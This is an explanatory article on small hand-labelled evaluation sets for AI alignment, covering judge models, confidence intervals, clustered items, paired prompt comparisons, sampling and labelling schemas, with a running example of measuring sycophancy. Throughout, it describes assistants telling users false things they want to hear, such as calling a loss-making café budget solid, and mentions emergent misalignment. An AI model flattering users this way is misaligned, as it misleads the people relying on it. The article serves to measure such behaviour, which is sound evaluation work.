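# Small hand-labelled evaluation sets for AI alignment: precision, annotator agreement and overfitting

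## What is a golden set, and what does a score on it measure?

A golden set is a small, fixed collection of examples that people have carefully labelled by hand, so that the labels can serve as reference answers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, use these sets to test language models for behaviour that no simple program can detect, such as flattery or evasive refusals. Most sets hold between twenty and a few hundred examples. Their names vary, and *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code that models make up, calls its 138 responses a "gold set". Google's guide for developers, *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, asks for an "alignment dataset" of 30 to 50 examples, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use the term "validation set" in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

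Each example in the set is an item, which can be a prompt, a model's response, or a whole transcript (the full record of a conversation or of an AI agent's work on a task). A label is the verdict an annotator gives an item. The labelling schema is the list of categories or the scale that annotators choose from, together with the written rules for applying it. For example, Dubois and colleagues used four categories for refusals by AI agents, including one for agents that avoid the task without openly refusing. With a yes-or-no schema, annotators would have had to label those cases as either refusals or non-refusals, which would have changed the refusal count even though the agents behaved the same way.

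### One hundred conversations

Suppose a team wants to know how often its assistant is sycophantic, which here means telling users false things they want to hear. The team draws 100 conversations at random from its logs. Annotators read all of them and mark 10 as sycophantic and 90 as acceptable. A behaviour's prevalence is the share of cases in which it is present, so the team estimates the prevalence of sycophancy at 10%. The assistant's measured alignment is the share of conversations marked acceptable, which is 90%.

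The team cares about all of its conversations, not just the 100. It can express the uncertainty in generalizing from that sample with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 10 cases in 100, one standard method gives a range of roughly 5.5% to 17.4%.

The 10% is invented but close to a real figure. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. It used a broader definition of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user's view). An automatic classifier labelled the roughly 38,000 conversations. Anthropic's staff revised the classifier's instructions as they went and checked a small subset of its labels themselves. The 9%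 is therefore the share of conversations the classifier flagged, which may differ from the share careful human readers would have marked.

A language model that somebody has prompted to label or score outputs in place of a human is a judge. (Dubois and colleagues also list the names "LLM-as-a-Judge" and "autograder".) Suppose the team writes a prompt for a judge and runs it over the same 100 conversations:

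| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators marked it sycophantic | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Annotators marked it acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Two rates describe this judge. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 81 out of 90, or 90%. Both sound respectable, and yet the judge flags 17 conversations where the annotators marked 10, and more than half of its flags are wrong. The reason is that acceptable conversations outnumber sycophantic ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces a lot of false alarms. The expected share of flags is

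sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, an imperfect judge overcounts a behaviour when it is rare and undercounts it when it is common. The prevalence at which overcounting turns into undercounting depends on the judge's two error rates. (In the paper, a correct answer is the positive case, so "sensitivity" there corresponds to specificity here.) For the team's judge, that prevalence is one third, below which the judge makes the assistant look worse than it is.

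### Two meanings of "alignment score"

If a manager asks the team for its "alignment score", the team could defend at least three answers. The annotators found 90% of the conversations acceptable, and the judge passed 83%. The judge also agreed with the annotators on 89 of the 100 items, 8 that both flagged and 81 that both passed. The first two figures estimate how well the assistant behaves. The 89% agreement rate measures the judge, so it does not show whether the assistant flatters its users.

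The literature uses the word both ways. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that turn broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples. A judge is prompted to rate each response from 0, completely misaligned with human values, to 100, perfectly aligned, and the prompt ends with the words "Alignment score:". A response counts as misaligned if it scores less than 30 for alignment and more than 50 on a separate coherence scale, which excludes gibberish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also puts full alignment at 100, but it averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking a single answer. In both papers, a high score means that the judge rated the tested model as well aligned.

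In Google's guide, an alignment score is the percentage of the judge's labels that match the human ones, with 85% as an example of a target. The software company LangChain defines the term the same way in *Improve LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback*, and *Judging the Judges* (2024) also uses "alignment" for agreement between judge models and human annotators. Here a high score means the judge is performing well. Some work, such as *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), reports both quantities under separate names. Its "elicitation rate" measures how often a model shows a behaviour, and a correlation with 40 hand-labelled transcripts measures how well the judge scores that behaviour.

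It is safer to call the assistant's score "measured alignment" and the judge's score "judge-human agreement", because one can be low when the other is high. If the assistant flattered users in 60 of the 100 conversations and the judge flagged exactly those 60, measured alignment would be 40% and judge-human agreement would be 100%.

They also need different fixes. The team can edit the judge's prompt or the assistant's system prompt, the standing instruction that the assistant receives before every conversation. Changing the judge's prompt leaves the 100 conversations and their human labels as they were, so the team can rerun the judge in minutes and compare the results. If the team changes the system prompt instead, the assistant writes differently, and the old labels belong to replies it might no longer give. Somebody then has to generate fresh replies and either label them by hand or rely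 on the judge to label them. Testing judge prompts against a fixed set of human labels therefore takes much less work than testing system prompts, which probably explains why so much of the practical advice on golden sets is about judges.

Agreement has a trap of its own when the behaviour is uncommon. Google's *Build an expert judge* gives the case of test data in which 90% of the items are passes: a lazy judge that answers PASS every time scores 90% and catches no failure at all. The running example has exactly this make-up. On raw agreement the lazy judge would beat the team's working judge, 90% to 89%. (Kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance, would put the lazy judge at zero.)

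### The loop that OpenAI published in 2023

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) gives an early and unusually clear account of how teams work with golden sets. Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules, and OpenAI wanted its model GPT-4 to help write those rules as well as apply them. Policy experts first write a guideline, then use it to label a small number of examples, which OpenAI calls a golden set. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the definitions and clarify the text. GPT-4 then labels the examples again, and the cycle repeats "until we are satisfied with the policy quality". According to OpenAI, this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

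This loop is a good way to write policy, because a disagreement over a concrete post exposes a vague definition faster than a meeting does. It has a weakness as a measurement, because the same examples guide the revision and show the improvement. Once the experts have rewritten a rule so that GPT-4 labels an example correctly, that example is no longer evidence of how GPT-4 will label new posts. OpenAI calls for careful monitoring and validation of the output afterwards, but no step in the loop adds new labelled examples.

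The policy is both the experts' labelling schema and the model's prompt, so clarifying it can change the right label for an old item. Labels can also change when the schema doesn't. For *Refusing the Impossible*, annotators labelled the 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then reviewed every item on which the judge had disagreed and settled its label against the rubric. Agreement with the resulting labels was 94%. The review was reasonable because annotators make mistakes, but it excluded any item on which the annotator and the judge had made the same mistake. Reviewing only disagreements can raise the agreement figure or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

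The loop has since become common advice. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* also uses the term "golden set" for the hand-assigned scores, and tells users to test each version of a judge prompt against them. Google's guide tells developers to revise the judge's prompt until it reaches the target. Both companies warn about overfitting, here meaning fitting a prompt to the peculiarities of the items used to revise it, and Google adds a "final exam" on 20 labelled items not used in the revisions.

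The number the team reports from its 100 conversations can be misleading in four ways. A different random sample of 100 would have given a different count, and with so few items the difference can be large. The annotators may have misread some conversations or applied the schema inconsistently, which would make some reference answers wrong. A judge with the error rates in the table will distort any count based on its labels for conversations that no human has read. And if the team kept editing a prompt until the score on these 100 items rose, some of that improvement will not carry over to new items.

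### Why the sets stay small

A much larger set would ease several of these problems, but teams keep their sets small mostly because experts' time is expensive. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes human grading as the gold standard, but expensive and slow. The cost multiplies for subjective qualities such as tone or harmfulness, where Dubois and colleagues advise using several raters per item because individual raters disagree and have biases.

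Published studies therefore limit how much they label by hand. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond when users disagree with them. Hand-labelling every response was not feasible, so one expert labelled 320 to check the judge, and a second expert labelled 100 of those. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which studies models that give in to a user's challenge, used 152 human-labelled items, 30 of which were labelled by more than one annotator. Less than a third of the items in the first study and about a fifth in the second got a second opinion, so there is less evidence about the quality of the labels than about the judge.

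Labelling by hand is even harder when transcripts are long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of AI agents whose records run to hundreds or thousands of pages, and points out that reviewers' time cannot grow in step with the volume. The single run it analyses, in which an agent and its 79 sub-agents tried to produce a machine-learning paper, generated about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that one item would take about 650 hours.

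When a behaviour is rare, most of the labelling effort goes on items that don't contain it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A team that sampled messages at random would have to read about 100,000 to find ten, the number that the sycophancy team found in 100. For this reason, as well as sampling ordinary traffic, OpenAI built test sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad responses. It cautions that error rates on these sets do not represent average use. A team can use such a set to compare how well a new model and an old one handle hard cases, but not to estimate how often users get a bad answer.

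There is also a case for starting small. Anthropic's engineers recommend 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which show up in small samples. They add that more mature systems may need larger and harder sets. This advice seems right for debugging. If a new system prompt cuts sycophancy from half of all conversations to a tenth, 50 items will usually reveal the drop. A set that small helps much less once the assistant is fairly good and the team wants to know whether a 10% rate has fallen to 7%, a difference of three conversations in 100.

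## How precise is a score from a few dozen or a few hundred items?

The standard error describes how far a score, such as the sycophancy team's 90%, typically moves from one random sample to the next. To derive it, count each acceptable reply as 1 and each sycophantic one as 0, and let p be the true share of acceptable replies across all the team's conversations. The variance of one such score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n, and taking the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

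standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The team doesn't know p, so it substitutes the 90% it observed and gets a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the team's interval is 90% plus or minus 5.9 points, or 84.1% to 95.9%. Statisticians call this the Wald interval.

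### Where the usual interval fails

The Wald interval can be absurd when there are few items or the score is extreme. For 18 acceptable replies out of 20, it runs from 77% to 103%. For 100 out of 100, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a hundred conversations can't prove that the assistant is perfect. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval for this reason.

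The Wilson interval avoids the step that causes the trouble, which is putting the observed score into the standard error. Instead, it tests every possible true value p using the standard error that p itself would imply, and keeps those values for which the observed score p̂ lies within z = 1.96 standard errors:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

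[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 90 out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5%. It extends further below 90% than above it because the true score can be at most 10 points higher but could be much lower. For 18 out of 20, the interval is 70% to 97%. A Wilson interval never goes below 0% or above 100%.

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same numbers. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p was before anyone saw data. The simplest prior treats all values as equally plausible. With this prior, after s acceptable and f sycophantic replies, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). The team's posterior is Beta(91, 11), and its middle 95% runs from 82.5% to 94.4%. This range can be interpreted more directly than a confidence interval, because given the prior, the true share has a 95% probability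 of lying within it.

How many items does a wanted precision take? Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated this for a simplified version of the Wilson interval. These are the numbers of items needed for a 95% interval that extends no more than the stated distance on each side:

| True share | 10 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
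|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 140 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 108 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 69 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 48 | 93 | 314 |

Only items that contain the behaviour count towards these totals when estimating a judge's sensitivity. The team's judge flagged 8 of 10 sycophantic conversations, a sensitivity of 80% with a Wilson interval from 49% to 94%. To estimate sensitivity to within 5 points, the team would need 245 sycophantic conversations, which means labelling about 2,450 conversations at a prevalence of 10%. A set of 100 can therefore give a usable estimate of the assistant's score but a nearly useless estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

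### No failures in 100 items

If the annotators find no sycophancy in 100 items, the team can put a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3% on the true failure rate. If that rate were p, the chance that all 100 items were clean would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p = 2.95%. For n clean items, the bound is roughly 3/n, or about 10% for 30 items and 1% for 300.

The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7% for 100 clean items. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how models' protective interventions vary with the way people access them, used it for cells of 30 runs each. The interval ran from 0% to 11.4% for a behaviour that never appeared in 30 runs, and from 88.6% to 100% for one that appeared in every run.

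By the same arithmetic, a small set can easily miss a rare behaviour. If the assistant does something harmful in 1% of conversations, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team needs 299 conversations. A clean score on 100 items is therefore decent evidence against a failure rate of 5%, but very weak evidence against a rate of 1%, which would mean ten thousand failures a day for an assistant with a million daily conversations.

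### When the central limit theorem is good enough

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises researchers to compute standard errors from the central limit theorem and report them next to every score. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that these standard errors are unreliable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

Their case rests on simulations in which they knew the right answer. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, which makes 80,000 sets in all. They then computed several kinds of interval and counted how often each contained the true rate, a quantity known as coverage. The Wald interval fell well short of its stated coverage on small sets, and so did the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the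 observed items. The Wilson and Beta intervals kept close to the promised coverage even at the smallest sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that guarantees at least the stated coverage, tended to be wider than necessary. By 100 items all the methods were approaching the right level. (Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for sets of under 100.)

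Bowyer and colleagues also give a real example, a 20-question LangChain test of tool use in which models had to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. For some of the models, including GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, the usual confidence interval collapsed to zero width or extended past the range of possible scores.

The simulated success rates came from the same flat distribution that the Beta interval's prior assumes, which may have given that interval an advantage. When the simulations drew the true rates from other distributions instead, the Beta intervals were too wide on the smallest sets, but the problem faded quickly as the sets grew.

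Miller's advice is mainly for evaluations with "a large number of questions", and Miller suggests, based on a worked example, that new ones should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks of thousands of items. So the disagreement is about sets of tens to hundreds of items, the size of most golden sets.

How reliable an interval is depends on the true score as well as the number of items. Exact calculation shows that when the true share of acceptable replies is 90%, the Wald interval contains it in 88% of samples of 20 items and 93% of samples of 100, while the Wilson interval contains it in 96% and 94%. The choice of method therefore hardly matters at 100 items and a score near 90%. But if the true share is 99%, the Wald interval from 100 items contains it only 63% of the time, because 37% of the samples contain no failures and give an interval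 of zero width. The Wilson interval still contains it 92% of the time. With 1,000 items and a failure rate of 0.1%, the Wald interval again contains the true share only 63% of the time, so a larger set does not solve the problem if failures are also rarer.

The number of successes or failures, whichever is smaller, is a better guide to whether Miller's formula is reliable than the size of the set. The formula is fine with dozens of each, but not with fewer than about ten of either. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and does no worse on large sets, so there is little reason not to use it every time.

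### When items resemble one another

Every formula so far assumes that the items are independent. In many test sets they aren't, because people write a few scenarios and then make several versions of each. Suppose the team writes 20 scenarios with 5 versions of each, instead of sampling its logs. In one scenario, a user shows the assistant a flawed business plan and asks for praise. If the assistant flatters the user in one version, it will probably do so in the others, so each additional version adds less information than a new scenario would.

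The size of this loss depends on the number of items per group, m, and on the correlation r between scores in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. If each score has variance σ², the sum of m independent scores has variance mσ². Correlation adds a term for every ordered pair of items, m(m − 1)rσ² in all. The variance therefore grows by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

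With 5 variants and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The team's 100 items therefore provide as much information as about 38 independent ones (100/2.6). If 90% of the replies are acceptable, the Wilson interval widens from 83–95% to about 77–96%. Anglin recommends a further correction for the small number of groups, which would reduce the effective size to about 34.

Writing more variants of each template barely increases the effective size. With 20 templates and 10 variants of each, the team would have 200 items but an effective size of only 43, and adding more variants could never raise it above 50. Doubling the number of templates to 40, with 5 variants of each, would also give 200 items, but with an effective size of 77.

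Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test, RACE-H. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40, and the thousands of questions give about as much precision as 130 independent ones.

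Correlation between prompts can also make safety results less precise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a result from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 3.1%. If they had come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the upper end would be about 4.2%.

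A team rarely knows r and can't estimate it well from a small set. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the standard corrections for grouped data understate the error when there are few groups, and many benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated sets made of groups of five. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping kept its coverage at all sizes. An easier remedy is to write more scenarios and fewer variants of each.

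### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an assistant can flatter a user on one run and not on the next. Running each item several times can make a score more precise if much of the score's variance comes from this randomness.

Let each item have its own probability of an acceptable reply. Part of the variance of a score comes from differences in these probabilities, since another sample might contain easier or harder items. The rest comes from the randomness of the reply to a given item. If the team collects K replies per item and averages them,

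variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within items/K)/n

so repetition shrinks the second part and leaves the first untouched.

If the assistant always flatters the user in a tenth of conversations and never does in the rest, the standard error on 100 items is 3 points, whether each item gets one reply or four. If every conversation instead carries the same 10% risk of flattery, going from one reply per item to four cuts the standard error from 3 points to 1.5. Miller works through a case in between, in which the items' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two replies per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds.

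Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split on 99 programming problems, running 16 models five times per problem under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model's five runs all passed or all failed, so there was little randomness to average away. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The researchers also showed that counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems.

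Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its word choices are. At a lower temperature, the model may always succeed on an item it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fail on one it used to get right 40% of the time. The randomness then turns into differences between items, which running each item more times cannot reduce. The team would also be testing the assistant at a setting its users never see.

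Another argument against repeats in hand-labelled sets is that someone has to label every new reply. With 400 labels, 400 different conversations give a standard error of 1.5 points whatever the source of the variance, while 100 conversations with four replies each give between 1.5 and 3 points, depending on that source. Repeats make more sense when good scenarios are hard to write and replies are quick to label.

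The wording of the prompt also adds variance, which a test cannot measure if it phrases each scenario in only one way. In a five-day project in 2026, researchers tested 14 models on 26 rewordings of a few prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. The rewordings were meant to keep the meaning the same. The researchers also ran each original prompt 20 times to see how much the scores varied by chance. On the sycophancy test, rewording shifted almost all the models' scores by more than this chance variation. The evidence was weaker for honesty and persuasion. Most rewordings did not shift scores in a consistent direction across models and tests, but presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, mainly in the less capable models.

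The project used only two or three base prompts per test, and language models did the scoring, so its results can't establish how large the effect is in general. They do suggest that an interval based on a single phrasing is too narrow to describe the behaviour itself. *Brittlebench* (2026) and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) both add a term for wording to the variance formula, and this term shrinks when a team averages over several phrasings. *Not the Same Protector* acknowledges a related limit. All of its runs use a single scenario, so its intervals cover only the randomness of the replies.

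### Comparing two prompts on the same items

Often the team wants to know whether a change helped. Suppose the team writes a new system prompt, generates fresh replies to the same 100 user messages, and has annotators label them. The share of acceptable replies rises from 90% to 94%.

Both prompts were tested on the same items, which a comparison of their two confidence intervals ignores. Some messages invite flattery under any prompt, and comparing the scores item by item cancels out that shared difficulty. This helps more when the two systems behave similarly. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions.

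McNemar's test is the standard way to compare yes-or-no labels item by item. Suppose 86 items got acceptable replies under both prompts and 2 got sycophantic replies under both. Those 88 items don't show which prompt is better. On the other 12, the new prompt fixed 8 replies and spoiled 4. If the prompts were equally good, each of these 12 items would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would be 0.39. This p-value is far above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

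How the items split when two methods give different results can matter more than the size of the set. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 items, on which one method fixes 8 and spoils 1. The result is p = 0.04, which is stronger evidence than the team gets from 100 items. A change that alters fewer than six verdicts cannot reach the threshold even if every one is an improvement, because five improvements out of five are too likely to occur by chance.

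Before labelling anything, the team can work out what size of gain its set could detect. Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a real difference of a given size, and 80% is the customary target. If the two prompts differ on a share d of items and the true gain is g, the required number of items is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/g² = 7.85 × d/g²

The formula gives about 590 items when 12% of verdicts differ and the true gain is 4 points. To detect a fall in sycophancy from 10% to 7%, with 12% of verdicts still differing, the team would need about 1,050. Miller's worked example, which uses similar assumptions, gives 969. By the same formula, a team with 100 items could reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more.

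The number of items needed depends heavily on the share on which the two systems differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a small gain between two systems that rarely disagree can be better evidence than a slightly larger gain between two that often disagree. If the team's prompts differed on only 6% of items, detecting a 4-point gain would take about 295 items instead of 590. This favours testing small, targeted edits over complete rewrites. Sampling several answers per question can also help. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

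That seems to conflict with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that repetition adds little precision, mainly because they measured the precision of a single score, where differences between items dominate. In a comparison on shared items, most of those differences cancel, leaving largely the randomness of the replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found that this randomness usually exceeded the remaining variance between items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when analysed separately, by 8 when compared task by task, and by only 2 to 4 when the comparison also averaged over many answers. Temperature also matters, since Zhou and colleagues mostly used a low setting of 0.3, whereas Wang found that randomness tends to dominate between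 0.7 and 1. Both studies measured correct answers, not behaviour such as flattery, so a team would have to check which pattern its own assistant follows.

*Qistas* (2026), a fairness test in which models answer matched pairs of prompts, increased its number of refusal pairs from 30 to 50 based on a power calculation. Even then, the test can detect a three-to-one imbalance in refusals only if about 30 of the 50 pairs show a difference. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs, the software reports "insufficient sample" and an interval, with no significance test.

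Groups of related items also make it harder to compare models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 exam-style questions. For one pair, most of the gap in scores came from particular subjects. A calculation that ignored this put the number of questions needed to distinguish the two models at 432. Taking it into account raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

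### How often a small set picks the better model

Statistical significance is a stricter standard than a team needs if it only wants to pick the better of two prompts most of the time. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses existing results for hundreds of models to test whether small subsets of large benchmarks rank pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. The subsets had 10 to 1,000 questions, selected either at random or by methods designed to find representative questions. The paper defines the "minimum detectable ability difference" as the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time.

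With 10 random questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two models had to be 20 points apart to be ranked reliably. One of the methods for selecting questions reduced this gap to 12.5 points. With around 250 questions, the required gap was 2 points or less, and random selection did about as well as the specialised methods. Subsets were least useful for comparing models of similar strength. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for any 25-question subset to rank reliably.

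The figure of 250 questions for a 2-point gap rests on a looser standard than the figure of 590 items for a 4-point gain. The first requires only that the two scores come out in the right order 80% of the time, which takes a true gap of 0.84 standard errors. The second requires a significant result 80% of the time, which takes a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. By the looser standard, and with 12% of verdicts differing, the team's 100 items could pick the better prompt at least 80% of the time if the true gap was about 3 points or more.

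The 8-to-4 result is still some evidence for the new prompt. If the team starts with no opinion about how the differing items would split, the Beta calculation gives about an 87% probability that the new prompt is better. If switching has no drawbacks and neither prompt carries special risks, adopting the new one is reasonable. But the data don't justify announcing that it reduces sycophancy by 4 points, because they are also compatible with no improvement or a slight worsening. The 87% applies only if the team compared two prompts it had chosen beforehand. If it had tried twenty and kept the one with the highest score, luck would have played a larger part in the result.

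## How should items be chosen and labels defined?

The margins of error in the previous section mostly assume that the team drew its conversations at random. With a random sample, the team can estimate the population's failure rate without adjustment, but only about 10 of every 100 conversations it labels will be sycophantic, which leaves few to study.

### Random, stratified and enriched samples

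Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. If 5% of conversations are about relationships, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them on average, but may contain only two. With stratified sampling, the team can fix the number at five so that it doesn't vary by chance, or raise it to 30 to learn about relationship advice in particular.

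In enriched sampling, a team deliberately looks for failures. Suppose the team has 10,000 logged conversations, and a crude filter for effusive praise flags 1,000 of them. The team draws 50 conversations from the flagged 1,000 and 50 from the other 9,000. Annotators mark 25 of the first 50 as sycophantic and 3 of the second 50.

The failure rate in this set is 28%, but that figure mostly reflects the team's decision to take half its items from the suspicious tenth of the logs. To recover the population rate, the team weights each item by the inverse of its probability of being drawn. Each suspicious conversation had a 1 in 20 chance, so it stands for 20 conversations. Each of the others had a 1 in 180 chance and stands for 180:

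estimated prevalence = (25 × 20 + 3 × 180)/10,000 = 10.4%

Other rates need the same correction. In the raw set, the filter seems to have caught 25 of the 28 sycophantic conversations, a sensitivity of 89%. With the weights, it caught an estimated 500 of 1,040, or 48%.

Enrichment gives the team 28 sycophantic examples to study instead of about 10, but here it doesn't make the prevalence estimate more precise. The standard error is 3.1 points, the same as for a random sample of 100, because most of the uncertainty comes from three cases that each represent 180 conversations. Drawing 19 suspicious conversations and 81 others would reduce the standard error to 2.6 points but yield only about 14 sycophantic examples.

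The social media company Pinterest uses this method every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from a safety model, plus a small constant. For sampled posts with C views, a label Y of 1 (violation) or 0, and a draw probability p, the estimate is

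prevalence = Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

The constant gives every post that anyone viewed some chance of selection. This matters because weighting cannot recover a type of failure that had no chance of entering the sample.

Very unequal weights can make an estimate unreliable. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests ways of estimating failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Some reweighted estimates were far too low because the sampling covered the failures poorly, and others were far too high because a single rare failure in the sample dominated the total. Even so, plain random sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the targets. Dobi and colleagues flag estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations, and experts recheck those posts before anyone treats a sudden rise as real.

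Reweighting works only if the team knows each item's probability of being selected. Many golden sets include items from user complaints, bug reports or an engineer's memory, whose selection probabilities are unknown. A failure rate that includes these items describes only the set itself. If the team wants both a rate and a collection of known failures, it should keep the randomly sampled items separate and compute the rate from those alone.

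### What hard cases are good for

Easy items rarely show which of two judges is better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 60 versions of a judge, built from ten models and several prompts and settings, mark 600 exam answers as correct or incorrect. On 429 answers, all 60 gave the same verdict. Only 47 answers produced less than 90% agreement, and the choice of design mattered more on those. (The researchers took the majority verdict as the truth wherever agreement reached 90%, so the average accuracy of 96.5% leaves out any mistake that nearly all the judges shared.)

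Borderline items also reveal gaps in the labelling rules. When experts at Pinterest review posts that the judge wrongly flagged, they typically find borderline material, which they use to tighten the judge's prompt.

Anthropic recommends including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because a test with only one kind rewards a model for always behaving the same way. A sycophancy test, for example, needs conversations in which the user is right. Otherwise, an assistant that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.

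Anthropic also says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test item, a standard many borderline items would fail. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the team uses borderline items to improve its rules before it starts measuring. It should still keep them in the random sample, because users will keep having such conversations and the measured rate should reflect that.

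### One transcript under three schemas

Suppose a user tells the assistant they plan to quit work and open a café. They paste in a budget that breaks even in the third month and ask whether the numbers look solid. The assistant replies that the plan is inspiring and the numbers are solid. Two paragraphs later, it mentions that the budget leaves out rent, and that with rent included the café would lose money all year.

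| Schema | What the annotator records | Credit towards measured alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail: a reply fails if it contains a false statement that the user wants to hear | Fail, because the numbers are not solid | 0 |
| Scale from 1 (frank) to 5 (pure flattery): 4 and 5 count as sycophantic | 3, because the reply flatters and then corrects itself | 1 |
| Checklist of four faults: the score is the share that are absent | False reassurance: yes. Exaggerated praise: yes. Serious problem left out: no. Correct view dropped under pressure: no | 0.5 |

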